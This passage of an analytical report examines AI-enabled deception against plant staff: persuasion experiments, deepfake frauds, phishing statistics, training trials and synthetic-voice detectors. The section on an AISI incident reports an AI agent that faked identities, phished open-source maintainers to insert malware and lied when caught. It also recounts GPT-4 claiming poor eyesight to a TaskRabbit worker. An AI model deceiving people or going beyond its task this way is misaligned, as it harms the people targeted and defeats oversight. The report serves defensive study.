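Only 22 people completed the study, so the difference in compliance amounts to about six people. Ten others withdrew, and those who stayed may have been the ones who most enjoyed the conversations. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some participants may have had more use for the tool. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their ordinary work, and had far less practice than real scammers.

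Still, this is one of the few experiments in which AI got people to do something that resembles a step in an attack. Software that an employee installs for a trusted friend can carry malicious code while looking as harmless as a puzzle game. The experiment did not test whether people would install the software on a work computer, where their employer may have forbidden or blocked it.

### Results that change with the subject

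Experiments at Google DeepMind give reason to doubt that persuasion works the same way everywhere, so a result about donations may not be a fair guide to persuasion in a control room. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden aim of steering them towards one option. A comparison group read cards with arguments that favoured one side.

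The researchers then offered participants a chance to act on their choice. Some offers involved giving up or risking part of a small bonus, while others only asked for a commitment in principle, such as agreeing to sign a petition or speak to an adviser. The table shows where the model had a statistically significant effect compared with the cards.

| Subject | Beliefs | Commitment in principle | Money |
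|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Public policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Food supplements | Mixed | No | No |

The model did best with investments and worst with supplements. In one of the supplement conditions, talking to it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than reading the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it dull and repetitive. They also found that the cards were unusually persuasive about supplements, so the weak result doesn't show that people guard their health more carefully than their money. The differences do show that success with one subject is a poor predictor of success with another, and all three subjects are more like each other than like running a chemical plant.

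The researchers also measured how often the model used manipulative tactics separately from how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. When they told the model to use such tactics, about 30% of its replies on public policy contained one, such as an appeal to fear or guilt. When they gave it only the hidden aim, about 9% did. Yet the two versions often changed people's beliefs and behaviour to a similar extent. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, though this may be because the model used them when someone was already resisting. If calm argument works about as well as pressure, staff who listen for threats and emotional language will miss some of the attempts that work.

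Results also differed between countries, mostly between India and the other two. A multinational company therefore could not safely assume that the results of a test on its British staff would apply to its staff elsewhere.

### Whether the results carry over to a dangerous act at work

These experiments can be read as a warning, first because they share methods with real attacks. The experts' email in Heiding and colleagues' study combined a respected sender with a deadline, much as a false order combines authority with urgency. The experiments also recorded real behaviour, as people clicked, gave away money and installed software without knowing that the attempt to influence them came from a machine. Hofling's study of nurses shows that trained staff can obey a dangerous order from a stranger, so it would be rash to assume that professionals can't be deceived.

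The most obvious difference is how much people stand to lose. A participant who gave the whole bonus to charity lost £1, a donation that Hackenburg and colleagues call low-stakes. An operator who opens the wrong valve may lose a job or be injured, and knows it. Participants had no rule to break or logbook to complete. They had also agreed to the conversation and were paid for it, and the typical discussion of a policy lasted 14 minutes, whereas an operator can hang up.

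Training should also help, though perhaps only modestly. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But the more knowledgeable participants had only ordinary familiarity with a political question. An operator's knowledge is much deeper and, unlike most political opinions, can be confirmed with instruments. That knowledge is less useful against claims about things the operator cannot see, such as a fault the manufacturer has supposedly found in the equipment.

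These objections are strongest when the danger is visible and much weaker when the deception hides it, because people judge an act by the consequences they expect. The girl in Volgodonsk, for example, thought she was carrying money. Someone who believes a file contains a routine update makes the same kind of decision as a participant who clicks a link, even if the file will later stop a turbine. The phishing and app experiments are therefore fairly good evidence of how people respond to requests that seem harmless, and these are the requests that give attackers access to machines.

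These experiments are weak evidence of whether AI could persuade staff to follow an order that plainly breaks a safety limit. AI might add little where people already comply readily. Hofling's caller persuaded nearly every nurse with only a title and an impatient manner. Adding many factual claims could hardly have improved on that, and might have given the nurses more to question. AI could make more difference with staff who hesitate and ask why, because it can immediately produce a technical answer to each objection, but those staff are also the most likely to check the answer with somebody else.

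The simulators that nuclear operators train on could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could have skilled human callers and an AI caller give crews identical instructions, some harmless and some outside the plant's limits. If the AI did better than the human callers only with the harmless instructions, the danger of the others would be protecting against its advantage. If it did better with both, the results on donations and opinions would deserve much more weight than they do now.

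## AI deception observed outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, where much more than a £1 bonus is at stake, criminals have used AI to impersonate executives and steal millions. In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive a software developer without anyone telling it to.

### Fake executives

By late January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup had sent fraudsters HK$200 million (about $26 million) in 15 transfers. He had joined a video call with deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to the police account in Hong Kong Free Press (2024), the fraudsters impersonated everyone on the call except him, using recordings from YouTube. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first but set his doubts aside.

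The employee worked in the finance department, so a request to transfer money was not unusual. Seeing several colleagues on the call probably also reassured him. The nurses in Rank and Jacobson's study could consult real colleagues, but the attackers had faked the ones on this call. A spokeswoman for Arup, quoted in ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*, said the fraud had not affected the company's operations or internal systems.

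Fideuram, an Italian private bank, reportedly sent fraudsters about €95 million in February 2026, mostly to China and Hong Kong. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice* relays an account that two unnamed people gave to Reuters. The bank's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the chief executive of the parent company and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. Someone using a clone of a senior lawyer's voice then called to confirm the request, and Molesini asked the finance department to make the transfers. Authorities helped recover about €53 million and about €36 million is still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained in the published figures.

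The bank declined to comment. *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*, published by TechRadar, relies on the same Reuters report, so it doesn't independently confirm the story. *AI-klonad röst fick banken att skicka 95 miljoner euro*, published by the Swedish business site Dagens PS, adds that prosecutors in Milan have reportedly opened at least three investigations into similar frauds. This makes the outline plausible, but the claim that AI produced the lawyer's voice still depends on the two unnamed people.

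Fideuram's finance department received the instruction from the real chairman, who had himself been deceived. If the staff had called him on a number they knew, he would have confirmed the order. Out-of-band verification would have had to reach the chief executive or the lawyer whom the fraudsters were impersonating to expose the fraud. An operator who receives a false order from a deceived supervisor is in the same position as the finance staff.

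A similar attempt at Ferrari in 2024 failed. Coinlive's *Sophisticated Scam Targets Prominent Italians Using AI Voice Technology* reports only that an executive grew suspicious of a caller posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. In the version widely reported at the time, the executive asked which book Vigna had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up. An attacker who had read Vigna's messages might have known the answer. Dagens PS describes another failed attempt, in 2025, which used the cloned voice of the chief executive of Truecaller, a caller-identification company. An employee checked the call and made no payment.

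As with the Russian arsons, nobody can work out a success rate from these stories, because companies have little reason to announce the calls they see through. In early 2025, for example, callers imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and approached some of the country's best-known business people, including Giorgio Armani, according to The Star's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* (2025). One of them, Massimo Moratti, sent nearly €1 million, which he later got back. Although several targets are known, the total number of people the callers tried is not.

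The attackers in all these cases wanted money. Calls to hedge funds that became public in August 2026 are closer to an industrial attack, because the callers reportedly used cloned voices to ask for security codes. They presumably wanted the codes to steal money, but a similar request at a plant could give an intruder access to control systems.

### AI in official fraud figures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, was the first edition to give losses from AI-related fraud (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026), so there is no earlier figure to compare them with.

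| Kind of complaint | Total losses in 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and similar fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

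Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive, supplier or other trusted party to get a company to pay, is the category closest to the frauds at Arup and Fideuram. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints in that category were AI-related. Their average loss was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for the category as a whole. The difference may not be due to AI, because a company that loses a lot has more reason to investigate and discover that a voice was synthetic.

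The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved, so the true share is probably higher than 4.3%. But the AI label covers any complaint that reports AI-related information, and in some of those cases a person may have done all the deceiving. The 4.3% is therefore best read as the share of losses in which someone noticed or suspected AI.

The FBI also describes job applicants who may be using synthetic voices in online interviews. Reported losses are fairly small, at almost $13 million, and the bureau says the aim generally appears to be access to private computer networks. For an industrial company, such access may be more worrying than a stolen payment, because an impostor who gets the job receives an account and a password, and colleagues have good reason to answer a new employee's questions.

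Fraud victims can also sometimes get their money back, whereas physical damage can't be undone. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to fraudsters posing as their lawyers. When the FBI contacted the receiving bank, the full amount was still in the account. Fideuram recovered more than half its money. Plant operators who discover a deception a day later may be able to protect other equipment, but they can't reverse a chemical release.

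None of the published accounts of these frauds mentions broken equipment or injuries. The FBI's figures would probably not reveal such a case, because its list of crime types has no category for sabotage. Even its ransomware loss figures normally exclude lost business and equipment. Investigators of an industrial accident could also mistake a deceived operator's action for an ordinary error if nobody asked who had called the operator beforehand.

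Researchers at the University of Nebraska at Omaha plan to test how effectively deepfakes can get attackers into critical infrastructure organisations, and then which countermeasures work best. The experiments should help show how deepfakes enable access, but they do not appear to include asking staff to operate equipment.

### Whether AI has increased phishing

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) concludes that the effort of writing emails is probably not the main limit on phishing. If it were, attacks should have surged after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but the paper found no surge. The FBI recorded no notable increase from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, saw attacks rise until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, and it attributed the drop to the closure of a service that gave away free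 web addresses.

Cormac Herley argues that some scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Better writing wouldn't help these scammers. The argument doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to deceive one particular engineer, because that attacker can't wait for a more gullible one to reply.

Newer figures still show no lasting surge. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2023* (2023) covers the months around ChatGPT's release, and its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) covers the most recent months. The table also includes figures from APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2025* (2025) and its annual review (2026).

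| Period | Phishing attacks counted |
|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 1,270,883 |
| January–March 2023 | 1,624,144 |
| April–June 2023 | 1,286,208 |
| April–June 2025 | 1,130,393 |
| October–December 2025 | 853,244 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,069,681 |

The latest total is about 16% below the total for the last full quarter before ChatGPT, but there are signs of a recent rise. APWG's count for June 2026 was its highest for any month since April 2023. *Phishing Activity* (2026), a separate count by the Cybercrime Information Center, shows that reports rose 43% from February–April to May–July. This could be the start of the gradual increase that Lukošiūtė and Swanda allowed for, or the work of a few busy gangs. According to APWG, fraudulent requests for wire transfers rose 88% in one quarter, and much of that increase came from a single group.

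APWG's figures are also a poor measure of the attacks that matter most to a plant. APWG counts each phishing website as one attack, however many messages lead people to it. This count excludes phone calls and emails with malicious attachments, such as those that tricked employees of Ukrainian grid companies. One APWG member saw voice phishing increase by 20% and text-message phishing by 40% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, though it sells fraud protection and did not establish that AI was responsible.

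Attacks may have become more effective without becoming more common, which is the strongest reply to the sceptics. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, while losses increased from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. The average loss per complaint rose from about $63 to $1,127. More careful targeting, helped by AI, could produce that pattern.

But over the same years, phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064 while the total fell. Such an abrupt rise looks more like a change in how people reported phishing, or how the FBI classified it, than in whom attackers targeted. If so, the same change may explain part of the rise in losses, and the fall in total complaints is no more reliable as evidence for the sceptics.

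In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels to study how cybercriminals use AI. They found little evidence that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime or helped beginners overcome a lack of skill. Its disruptive uses were mainly in automation, including bots, first-contact emails and frauds that rely on social engineering.

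*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides discussion on a dark-web fraud forum into six stages and finds that AI comes up mostly in the early ones, where people acquire tools and skills. The stages in which they carry out a fraud and extract the money contained only 8 AI-related events out of more than 1,000. Forum discussion may understate actual use, because someone with a profitable automated caller has good reason not to describe it there. Hughes and colleagues also left out organised crime groups and states, and an attacker who wants to damage a power station is more likely to belong to one of those than to a forum for small-time fraudsters.

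### An AI agent that deceived people unasked

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, found an AI agent deceiving people on its own initiative in July 2026. Agents running on seven models were supposed to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, they took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

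In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to persuade them. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agent posted endorsements from accounts it controlled and sent emails under false names. When a user publicly pointed out the malware, the agent claimed it was there by accident and arranged more endorsements, timed to look independent. A maintainer refused the code.

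The agent's invented supporters served the same purpose as the fake colleagues on the Arup call. The attempt failed because people looked at the code itself, much as the policeman in Volgodonsk stopped the girl because of her rucksack. AISI warns that several cases came close to success and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. It found no evidence of resulting harm.

The agent did not target any industrial facility, but many companies build on open-source software, and the group behind the Dragonfly malware had already shown how malicious code can reach industrial engineers through software they trust. The agent lied to the maintainers simply as a way to complete its task, and an agent assigned to book a repair might use the same kind of deception.

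AISI's test conditions made this behaviour more likely than it would be in ordinary use. The institute deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it did not tell the agents to avoid social engineering. Some task prompts were also faulty and led an agent to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. The faulty prompts can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also overstepped when they had the instructions they needed.

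It is uncertain whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, though the maintainer would have faced the same pressure either way. AISI calls the evidence so far mixed. At one point, a smaller model that summarises Mythos 5's reasoning refused to continue, saying it would not assist with plans for social engineering. AISI took this as support for the view that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. The refusal suggests that the reasoning contained such a plan, but an agent could write the same plan while believing that the maintainer was part of the exercise.

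Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, but this is not a rate of deception. Only some of the 19 actions involved deceiving a person, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, because agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. AISI is now scanning about 40,000 earlier test samples for similar behaviour, which may give a better idea of how often it happens, at least in tests.

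Outside experts disagree about what the incident means. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that the system hacked because it was asked to, and that talk of "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that agents from several developers keep choosing methods their operators did not authorise, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this.

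Mitchell is right about the setting, since AISI asked for hacking and removed the filters. But the request was to break into a simulated network, which does not include pressuring a stranger, so her point explains the malicious code better than the invented people. AISI says the other incidents that AI developers disclosed that summer did not involve deceiving humans. Earlier deception documented by the evaluation organisation METR was aimed at automated graders. The case is therefore important as a first observation, but a single sustained episode is weak evidence about agents in general.

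Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says several of the recent incidents shared a simpler failure: nobody was monitoring the agents properly. AISI's general security systems detected unusual data leaving its network on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. A company with much less security expertise could make the same mistake when it lets an agent email suppliers or book maintenance.

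### People who work for an AI agent

An AI agent could pay a person to do physical tasks it can't do itself, such as turning a valve. In the best-known early test of this, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and asked for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

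A researcher handled some of the steps for GPT-4, so the test didn't show that the model could hire anyone by itself. The worker had little at stake and asked the right question, but could not check the answer. The maintainer in AISI's test was in a better position because they could inspect the code, regardless of who had sent it.

By 2026, some platforms let AI agents hire people directly for physical errands. Workers on these platforms know that the client is an AI agent, so they are not deceived about that, as the TaskRabbit worker was. They may still not know who controls the agent or what the errand is for. The agent may also lack this information if its operator has given it a false account of the job or split the job into harmless-looking parts.

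Human criminals already use people in this way. In a March 2025 case, the FBI traced $1.3 million stolen from a house buyer to the bank account of someone who was also a scam victim. The fraudsters had told the account holder to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The girl in Volgodonsk and the teenagers paid to burn railway equipment also acted for people whose purpose they did not know or only partly knew.

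Telling workers that the client is an AI agent therefore solves the smaller part of the problem. A platform could also record who is responsible for each agent. Martin argues in Scientific American that people have to take responsibility for what agents do because people create them and give them tasks. Such a record would help investigators and might deter some clients, but workers could not use it to judge whether a particular errand was safe.

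### What AI developers do about deception

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to detect misuse. Refusal works best when the harm is obvious from the request. Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested leading models on 100 realistic questions a hacker might ask and found that the models usually answered, though with only moderate accuracy. A legitimate security worker could have asked many of the same questions. Deceptive messages pose the same difficulty because a false maintenance notice can look just like a real one.

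AISI had switched off the cyber filters, so its test does not show how well they work. An OpenAI spokesperson correctly told Scientific American that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. It is unclear whether filters designed to catch cyberattacks would have stopped an agent from writing a friendly endorsement under a false name.

OpenAI, Google and other AI developers ban accounts for misuse and publish reports on what they find. These reports show that attackers have used language models for phishing and researching victims. Each company reports only the misuse it detects among its own users, so a rise in reported cases may mean only that detection has improved.

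Some evidence suggests that these measures help. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals mostly used mainstream AI products and that the built-in restrictions were having a real effect. Developers can also cut off people who depend on their commercial services. But Czybik and colleagues' phishing tool used freely available models, and developers can't ban people from models they run on their own computers. Bans are therefore likely to stop more small-time fraudsters than well-organised attackers, who can afford to run their own systems.

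In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made opposite decisions about whether to track manipulation as a severe risk in their safety frameworks, which set out which abilities each company must test for and when it must add safeguards. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would deal with the problem through its rules for model behaviour, its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, with a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

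OpenAI's approach is partly reasonable because the harm from a persuasive message depends largely on who sends it and what it asks for, and usage policies can take that into account. Google DeepMind's own experiments found that success with one subject did not reliably predict success with another, so a single threshold for manipulation would be hard to set. But usage policies are designed mainly to stop people from misusing a model, and AISI's researchers were not trying to deceive anyone. A developer that wants to catch this behaviour before release has to test how its agents treat people who stand in the way of a goal. It could use actors playing maintainers or technicians, without giving the agents access to the public.

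## Trials of training, warnings and detection

Many employers try to teach their staff to recognise deception. The usual method is embedded training, in which the employer sends fake phishing emails and anyone who clicks lands on a web page that explains the mistake. Researchers have studied this method on tens of thousands of employees.

### Training after a fake phishing email

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, report an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. They randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each employee one fake email a month for eight months, using ten different emails in all. Four groups saw different kinds of training page when they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error message.

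Averaged over the ten emails, just under 14% of untrained staff clicked, compared with about 12% of trained staff, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. Click rates varied far more from one email to another, as these four examples show. The last column gives the range across the four training groups.

| Subject of the email | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
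| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training worked well against the email that hardly anyone fell for but did almost nothing against the most effective one. Attackers choose their own messages, so the bottom row is probably the better guide to a determined attack. Even at the average rates, if an attacker writes to five engineers who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is about 52% if they are untrained and 47% if they are trained.

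Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the eighth, so an employer can't solve the problem by giving a few gullible people more training.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who were offered one and did not finish it. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may explain part of this difference, because completing a static page brought no such benefit. If finishing were only a sign of a careful person, it should have predicted fewer clicks in both cases. But the interactive lessons required people to answer every question and fewer people finished them, so completing one may be a stronger sign of a careful person.

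In an earlier experiment, embedded training made employees fall for phishing more often. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company, who each received eight fake phishing emails over 15 months. A random half saw a training page if they fell for one. That half took a dangerous step, such as entering a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times in the half without training. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. False reassurance could explain the result, but only 151 of the 1,000 people invited to complete the questionnaire did so.

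Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, examined the records of 19,341 university employees. About 20% of people who clicked on one fake email also clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for them, the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Perhaps people learn that clicking is safe when a mistake has no consequences. The records can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click, because everyone who clicked was sent to the page.

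### Warnings before the decision

Lain and colleagues also tested warnings displayed above the fake emails, and these worked much better than the training. Of three groups of about equal size, one received no warning, one received a short warning, and one received a detailed warning that listed what was suspicious.

| Warning above the email | Clicks |
|---|---|
| None | 3,964 |
| Short | 1,427 |
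| Detailed | 1,289 |

The short warning cut clicks by almost two-thirds, and adding more detail made no significant difference. Such warnings reach people while they are still deciding, including those who have never made a mistake. But the company put the warnings only on its own fake emails, so they were never wrong, and some staff may have learned that a warning meant a test. In ordinary use, software would also flag some genuine messages and miss some fake ones.

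Two experiments with university staff in the Netherlands came closer to a physical act. In one, reported in *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015), 31 people visited the offices of 118 employees and asked for their office keys. Of the employees who had received no warning about social engineering, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who had been warned. Half of the visitors used authority to persuade the employee, but this made no significant difference. Many of these employees evidently needed no appeal to authority, although it seems to have mattered a great deal to Hofling's nurses.

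In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2016) had four students phone 48 researchers at the University of Twente. The callers claimed the researcher's computer had a problem and asked them to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. Some departments had already received a leaflet about scams and a card holder printed with a reminder to verify requests.

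| Warning | Staff who ran the program |
|---|---|
| None, or none remembered | 12 of 26 (46%) |
| One week earlier | 1 of 11 (9%) |
| Two weeks earlier | 6 of 11 (55%) |

The protection seems to have vanished between the first and second weeks, but the difference between the last two rows is only five people. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0–41% for the one-week group and 23–83% for the two-week group. The researchers also counted people who did not remember the leaflet as unwarned, which may have left more attentive people in the warned groups and made the leaflet look more effective than it was. Even with this possible bias, the two-week group showed no clear benefit.

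CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, a summary by Bullée from the same project, also reports that the benefit of the warnings disappeared after a longer delay, for both the keys and the software. Its figures differ slightly from those in the papers (for example, it reports that 59% of unwarned staff gave up their keys), but the pattern is the same.

### Why a leaflet did better than months of training

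The delay between the lesson and the test is probably part of the answer. UC San Diego Health also requires a security course every year. Ho and colleagues found that staff who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it over a year before. The course may have done nothing, or it may have protected people for only a week or so, like the leaflet, in which case an average over the first month would hide most of the benefit.

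People seem to retain the knowledge for longer than that. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which scores on security quizzes took between one and five months to fall back to where they had started. In the telephone experiment, the people in the two-week group remembered the leaflet, but more than half still ran the program. Presumably they weren't thinking about scams when the phone rang. A later trial by Lain's group, also described by Ho and colleagues, fits this explanation. Staff who received training did no better than staff who received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. Training may therefore help mainly as a reminder, which is much cheaper to repeat than a course.

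The leaflet was also more specific. It described how scammers operate and how to respond, and the test that followed used a familiar kind of scam. The hospital staff received a different email each month, so a lesson about one was of limited use against the next. In *Social engineering*, a meta-analysis of many such trials, Bullée and Junger (2020) conclude that effective interventions are relatively intensive and have a specific focus.

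A lesson that resembles the test does not always help. Hydari and colleagues found that people more often clicked again when two successive emails used similar methods of persuasion. A page that people glance at after clicking may be too weak to overcome whatever attracted them to the message.

The leaflet also went to everyone in the chosen departments, whereas embedded training reaches only people who click, typically about one in ten in any month at UC San Diego Health. Compliance also had more room to fall where about half of the unwarned people complied than where 14% did.

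The practical lesson for a plant may be to warn people shortly before a period of higher risk. Industrial companies know in advance when a planned shutdown will bring calls and visits from unfamiliar contractors. A short briefing that week about one likely deception would take little effort. It would help less against an attacker who waits for a quieter period.

These trials mainly tested office workers, shop staff, hospital employees and academics, so they don't show how well a warning protects plant operators. They also don't show how well it protects people who hear a cloned voice, because the callers and visitors in the Dutch experiments used their own voices.

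### Reporting as the main benefit

Defenders of training can reply that trials should measure how quickly people report false messages rather than how many people click. If one person reports a false message quickly, the company can protect everyone else, even if several colleagues have already clicked.

The experiment by Lain and colleagues supports this argument. The company added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and staff used it at a steady rate for 15 months. About 10% of reports on the fake emails arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. The researchers estimate that a phishing campaign reaching 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, the first probably within five minutes. In the last five months of the experiment, staff reports also led to the discovery of 252 real phishing campaigns.

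The extra work was manageable. Apart from the fake emails, staff reported 7,191 messages, of which 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters. Software sorted most of them, and people had to classify only 689, about one and a half a day.

Reporting is less useful when an attacker approaches only a few people. Office staff who used computers all day reported 22% of the fake emails. Staff who mostly worked in one specialised program, such as a shop's sales system, reported 7.6% and were also the most likely to fall for them. If five people receive a message and decide independently, the chance of at least one report is about 71% at the higher rate and 33% at the lower. Control-room operators also spend much of their day in one specialised program. Their training makes them different from shop staff, but a company would be unwise to assume they report as often as office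 staff.

When a deceptive telephone call goes to a single operator, nobody else has a chance to notice the deception, but a report after the call can still protect the next site. People who have been deceived can also report it. Of the untrained employees who took the dangerous step, 6% reported the email immediately.

It is less clear whether training makes people report more. Lain and colleagues found that employees reported more often when they received confirmation that an earlier report was correct, but did not establish that the training pages had the same effect. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing a training page raised later reporting by only about 0.8 percentage points. They also found that pages explicitly urging people to report could largely remove the tendency to click again, while pages that marked up the clues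 in the email made it slightly worse. Defenders of training may well be right about reporting, but that mainly supports providing a simple button and quick feedback, and does little to justify the kind of training that most companies buy.

### Software that detects synthetic speech

Software might recognise synthetic voices that people can't. It relies on small traces that speech generators leave in the sound, so it tends to work best on generators similar to those in its training data.

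*Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight leading detectors against 17 generators, one pair at a time. No detector worked well against every generator, and some modern kinds of generator consistently got past the best detectors. A single average over many generators would have hidden this weakness. An attacker needs only one generator that works, and can try several if they have a way to test them against a similar detector.

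*AUDDT* (2025), which collects many sets of recordings for testing detectors, reports that one detector averaged about 71% accuracy on fake speech. The detector did reasonably well on some generators it had not been trained on, but its performance fell more sharply on recordings that combined different kinds of compression and other changes.

Phone networks and calling apps compress speech, which is a problem for deepfake detectors. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that compression sharply reduced the performance of detectors that otherwise worked well. The worst losses came from neural codecs, AI systems that compress speech into a compact code and then rebuild it. Some calling software uses neural codecs to save bandwidth, and many voice generators use them to produce speech, so a genuine call can contain the same traces as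 a fake one.

Cleaning up a noisy call can cause similar errors. *AUDDT* found evidence that some methods of training detectors make them more likely to flag genuine speech as fake after software has enhanced it. Calls from loud plants benefit most from noise reduction, so they could also produce the most false alarms.

Detectors are improving. Xu (2026), in *What Survives the Codec Shift*, combined a detector with an analysis of what remains in a recording after software has removed the voice. The combined system had a 54% lower equal error rate than the best competing system that Xu retrained, and a 61% lower rate on fake speech from codecs it had not been trained on. The equal error rate is a detector's error rate when it is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. A 54% reduction would, for example, lower a rate of 10% to 4.6%,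 which would still mean too many false alarms for a busy control room.

Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would miss lies told by human callers, as those behind the Russian arsons apparently were, and could flag a supplier who has an honest reason to use an automated voice. Software can instead track what the caller asks for, and a more natural voice clone would not defeat this approach. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched a video of a staged phone scam, with or without alerts from an AI system. But someone watching a video is under no pressure from the caller, and a false maintenance request may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a real one.

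### When almost every call is genuine

Deceptive calls to a plant are presumably rare, so most alarms will be false even with a good detector. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is false and that a detector catches 95% of false calls but also flags 1% of genuine ones. These figures are invented. In 10,000 calls, the expected numbers are:

- Correct alarms: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 = 99.99
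- Share of alarms that are correct: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99.99) = 0.0094, or about one in 106

Catching every fake call would barely help, since only one alarm in 101 would be correct. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of genuine calls instead would make about one alarm in 12 correct. A buyer should therefore give more weight to a detector's false alarm rate, measured on the plant's own calls, than to the percentage of fakes it catches.

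A plant that receives 100 calls a day would have about one false alarm a day. That may be acceptable if staff just check quickly with the supposed caller, but not if the software cuts off the call, which could be about a real emergency. The students in Skitka's experiment often followed a computer that was usually right, but operators will quickly learn that almost all of this detector's alarms are false, and they may stop taking them seriously.

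The absence of an alarm can also mislead people. The students in Skitka's study often missed events when their computer didn't prompt them, and an operator who knows that software screens every call may likewise ask fewer questions when it doesn't flag one. The few fake calls that the software misses could then be more convincing.

A detector would be far more useful if staff applied it only to calls that someone already found suspicious. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, about 18% of the real messages that staff reported were neither harmless nor spam. If the same share of reported calls were fake, about 95% of the detector's alarms would be correct, with no change to the software. The company handled its emails similarly. Its first filter let doubtful messages through to avoid blocking genuine ones, but the software that examined reported messages could be much stricter.

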